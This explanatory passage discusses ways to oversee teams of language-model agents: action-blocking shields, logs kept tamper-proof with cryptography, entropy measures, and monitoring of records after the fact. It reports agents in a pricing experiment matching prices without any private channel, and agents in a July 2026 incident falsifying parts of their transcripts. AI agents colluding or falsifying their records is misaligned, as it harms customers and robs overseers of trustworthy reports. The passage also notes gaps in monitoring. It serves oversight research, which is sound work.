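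The checkout block that helped with group orders in Paliskara and colleagues' tests of language-model agents works like a local shield, since it stops one listed action until a condition is met. A shield for shell commands or free text is harder to build, because the program has to predict what the text will do.

Reward penalties would not directly affect agents whose models receive no further training. An operator could change their prompts, tools or permissions instead. Weakening communication links may not work, since the sellers in Anthropic's pricing experiment matched prices even without a private channel.

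Entropy is easy to calculate when language-model agents choose from a short list, such as two servers. For free text, an evaluator first has to sort the messages into categories, and the entropy depends on the categories chosen. Accountability also needs reliable records. Alqithami's design includes cryptographic protection for the log, but Alqithami left it out of the simulations and assumed the records were trustworthy. Investigators of the July 2026 incident found that agents had falsified small parts of some transcripts, so a test with language-model agents would need to include cryptographic protection.

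Safety leads and written specifications have improved teams of language-model agents, but they are part of the team's organisation rather than an automatic feedback loop. The monitoring that OpenAI applied to the records of the July incident is closer to such a loop, with the security team as the controller. However, OpenAI tested it only on past records, so the agents had no chance to respond to an intervention.
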